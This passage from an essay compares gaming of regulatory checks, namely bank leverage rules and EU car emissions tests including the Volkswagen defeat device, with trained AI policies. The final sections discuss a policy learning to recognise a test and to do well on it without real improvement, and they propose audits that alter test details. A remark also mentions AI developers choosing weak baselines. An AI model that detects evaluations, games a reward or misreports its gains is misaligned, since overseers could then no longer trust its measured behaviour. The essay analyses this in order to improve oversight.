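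The objection is therefore right about the direction of the banks' response, but the size of the response also matters. Choi and colleagues found no clear increase in the banks' overall risk of failure, apparently because the banks closest to the limit had also raised more capital. They call the rule only partially effective because it reduced leverage but did not seem to make the banks safer.

European evidence is more favourable. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, found that banks below a planned minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent increased their risk-weighted assets by an extra 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of total assets. They also simulated minimums of 3, 4 and 5 per cent. The extra capital reduced the chance of serious trouble in every case, even when they tripled the estimated increase in risk.

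However, their measure of risk depends on risk weights, which Behn and colleagues' results suggest banks can understate. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by using market yields.

Acosta Smith and colleagues recommend using both ratios, because the risk-weighted ratio will constrain a bank that takes on too much risk to get round the leverage limit. The last row of the table shows a weakness in this approach: a bank that could also lower its risk weights would pass both. Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, later addressed this with a floor on how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement below the standard calculation. The floor is a fairly simple check on the output of a complex model, and it works even if nobody can find the model's error.

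### A laboratory test that every manufacturer knew

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and measures those emissions with a laboratory test. Until 2017 the test was the New European Driving Cycle, which prescribed the car's speed at every moment of a 20-minute run, approximately, on rollers. Manufacturers could tune an engine for those speeds and start the test with a fully charged battery so that the engine had less work to do.

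In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official US test from signals such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the controls on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, at full strength during the test and weakened them on the road, where emissions were up to 40 times the permitted level. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

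Software could recognise the test because its sequence was known in advance, not because the test was simple to describe. It could have recognised a much longer, more elaborate sequence just as easily if that had also been known in advance.

The CO₂ figures show the effect of tuning over many years. *On the way to 'real-world' CO₂ values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), defines the gap as the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value. Under the old test, the gap grew from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. Hills, cold weather and fast driving can explain why a gap exists, but probably not why it grew ninefold.

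In 2017 the EU began to replace the old test with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), meant to represent real driving better. Among cars registered in 2018, when both tests were in use, the gap was 33 per cent under the old test and 8 per cent under the new one, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024). The richer test therefore made the gap much smaller, though manufacturers still knew its speeds in advance.

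The changeover also gave manufacturers a reason to inflate their emissions results. The EU set its 2025 targets as percentage cuts from 2020 results under the new test, so higher results in 2020 would make the targets easier to meet. The campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that manufacturers planned to inflate them. It calculated that an extra 10 grams per kilometre would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. An AI developer that reports improvement over an earlier model has a similar incentive to choose a weak baseline.

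### Measuring cars on the road

In 2017 the EU introduced a road test for nitrogen oxides, in which a car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic. It still tests CO₂ in the laboratory, but since 2021 it has also required new cars to record their fuel use and distance travelled. ICCT (2017) had recommended measuring fuel use on the road, arguing that the new laboratory test alone would not close the gap between laboratory and road results.

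Dividing fuel used by distance driven is about as simple as a check can be. It is also difficult for a car to detect, because it covers all of the car's driving, with no separate test trip. An auditor therefore gets the benefit of a secret inspection schedule without having to keep anything secret.

Díaz and colleagues analysed these records for about 8 million cars.

| Cars registered in | Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
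|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 8 per cent for 2018, which came from drivers' reports. Drivers' reports for 2021 to 2023 give a gap of only 11 to 12 per cent, but also show a slight increase. The European Commission's first official figures were somewhat higher than the table's, at 23.7 per cent for petrol cars and 18.1 per cent for diesels in 2021, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*. Those figures covered only about 7 per cent of the cars registered that year, so the later analysis is probably a better guide.

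The gap for plug-in hybrids is so large mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do. In simplified form,

official emissions = emissions with the engine running × (1 − assumed electric share)

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre with its engine running. If the official calculation assumes that it covers 80 per cent of its distance on electricity, its official figure is 30 grams. If its owner rarely charges it and the true share is 20 per cent, it emits 120 grams, four times as much. More careful laboratory testing would not correct this, because the error is in the assumed share of distance driven on electricity.

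The regulation allows official emissions to fall much faster than real emissions. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for new cars fell by 28 per cent, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. When they left out zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16 per cent and the road figure by 1 per cent. Almost all of the real reduction came from people buying electric cars.

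The EU has not yet used the road records to decide whether manufacturers meet their targets, so the records are still a held-out diagnostic for that decision. The Commission has to assess whether to start adjusting manufacturers' results in 2030 for a growing gap between test and road emissions, and Díaz and colleagues want the adjustment to start as early as 2027. An adjustment would reward manufacturers for reducing emissions on the road, but it would also give them a reason to influence the records. Manufacturers build the recording devices and collect much of the data. National authorities have collected data separately since 2023, so an auditor can compare the two sets.

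Correcting a known fault can also be a political decision. The EU lowered the assumed electric share for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections.

### Banks, cars and learned policies

In banking, the complex check gave banks more figures to adjust, while the leverage ratio left them little to change except their actual assets and capital. In vehicle testing, however, a more elaborate laboratory procedure reduced the gap between laboratory and road results, and the remaining weakness was that manufacturers knew what the test would be. The evidence from the German loans therefore does not justify always choosing the simpler check, since that rule would have kept the old driving cycle.

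The comparison with learned policies is closest when an optimiser searches for high scores on a known test. Engineers tried engine settings and kept those that did well on the published test cycle, much as training keeps behaviour that earns reward. If only the test result counts, a setting that saves fuel just at the test's speeds is as good as one that saves fuel in all driving.

Firms differ from trained models because they face legal liability. Volkswagen faced criminal charges and paid billions of dollars over software that detected the emissions test, whereas tuning a car to do well on the test was largely legal. A firm's lawyers therefore have a reason to stop some exploits even when they would raise the score. Training does not treat these two kinds of exploit differently unless the developer builds the distinction into the reward, so a policy may learn to recognise a test as readily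 as it learns to do well on it.

Firms also adapt slowly. The gap under the old driving cycle grew for 15 years before regulators began to replace the test. A policy in training can go through thousands of updates in a day, so a review every few years would come far too late. But a developer can test each version before anyone uses it, while a bank supervisor may have to wait years for loans to default.

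Investigators could look for evidence of human intent in both industries. They could question Volkswagen's engineers and read their emails, and the interest rates German banks charged suggested how risky they really believed their loans were. A policy may exploit a test without anyone having intended it, so similar evidence may not exist. The auditor can instead copy the policy and run it repeatedly on the same case, each time changing one detail that the policy might use to detect the test. For a car, this could mean repeating the laboratory run while someone turns the steering wheel.
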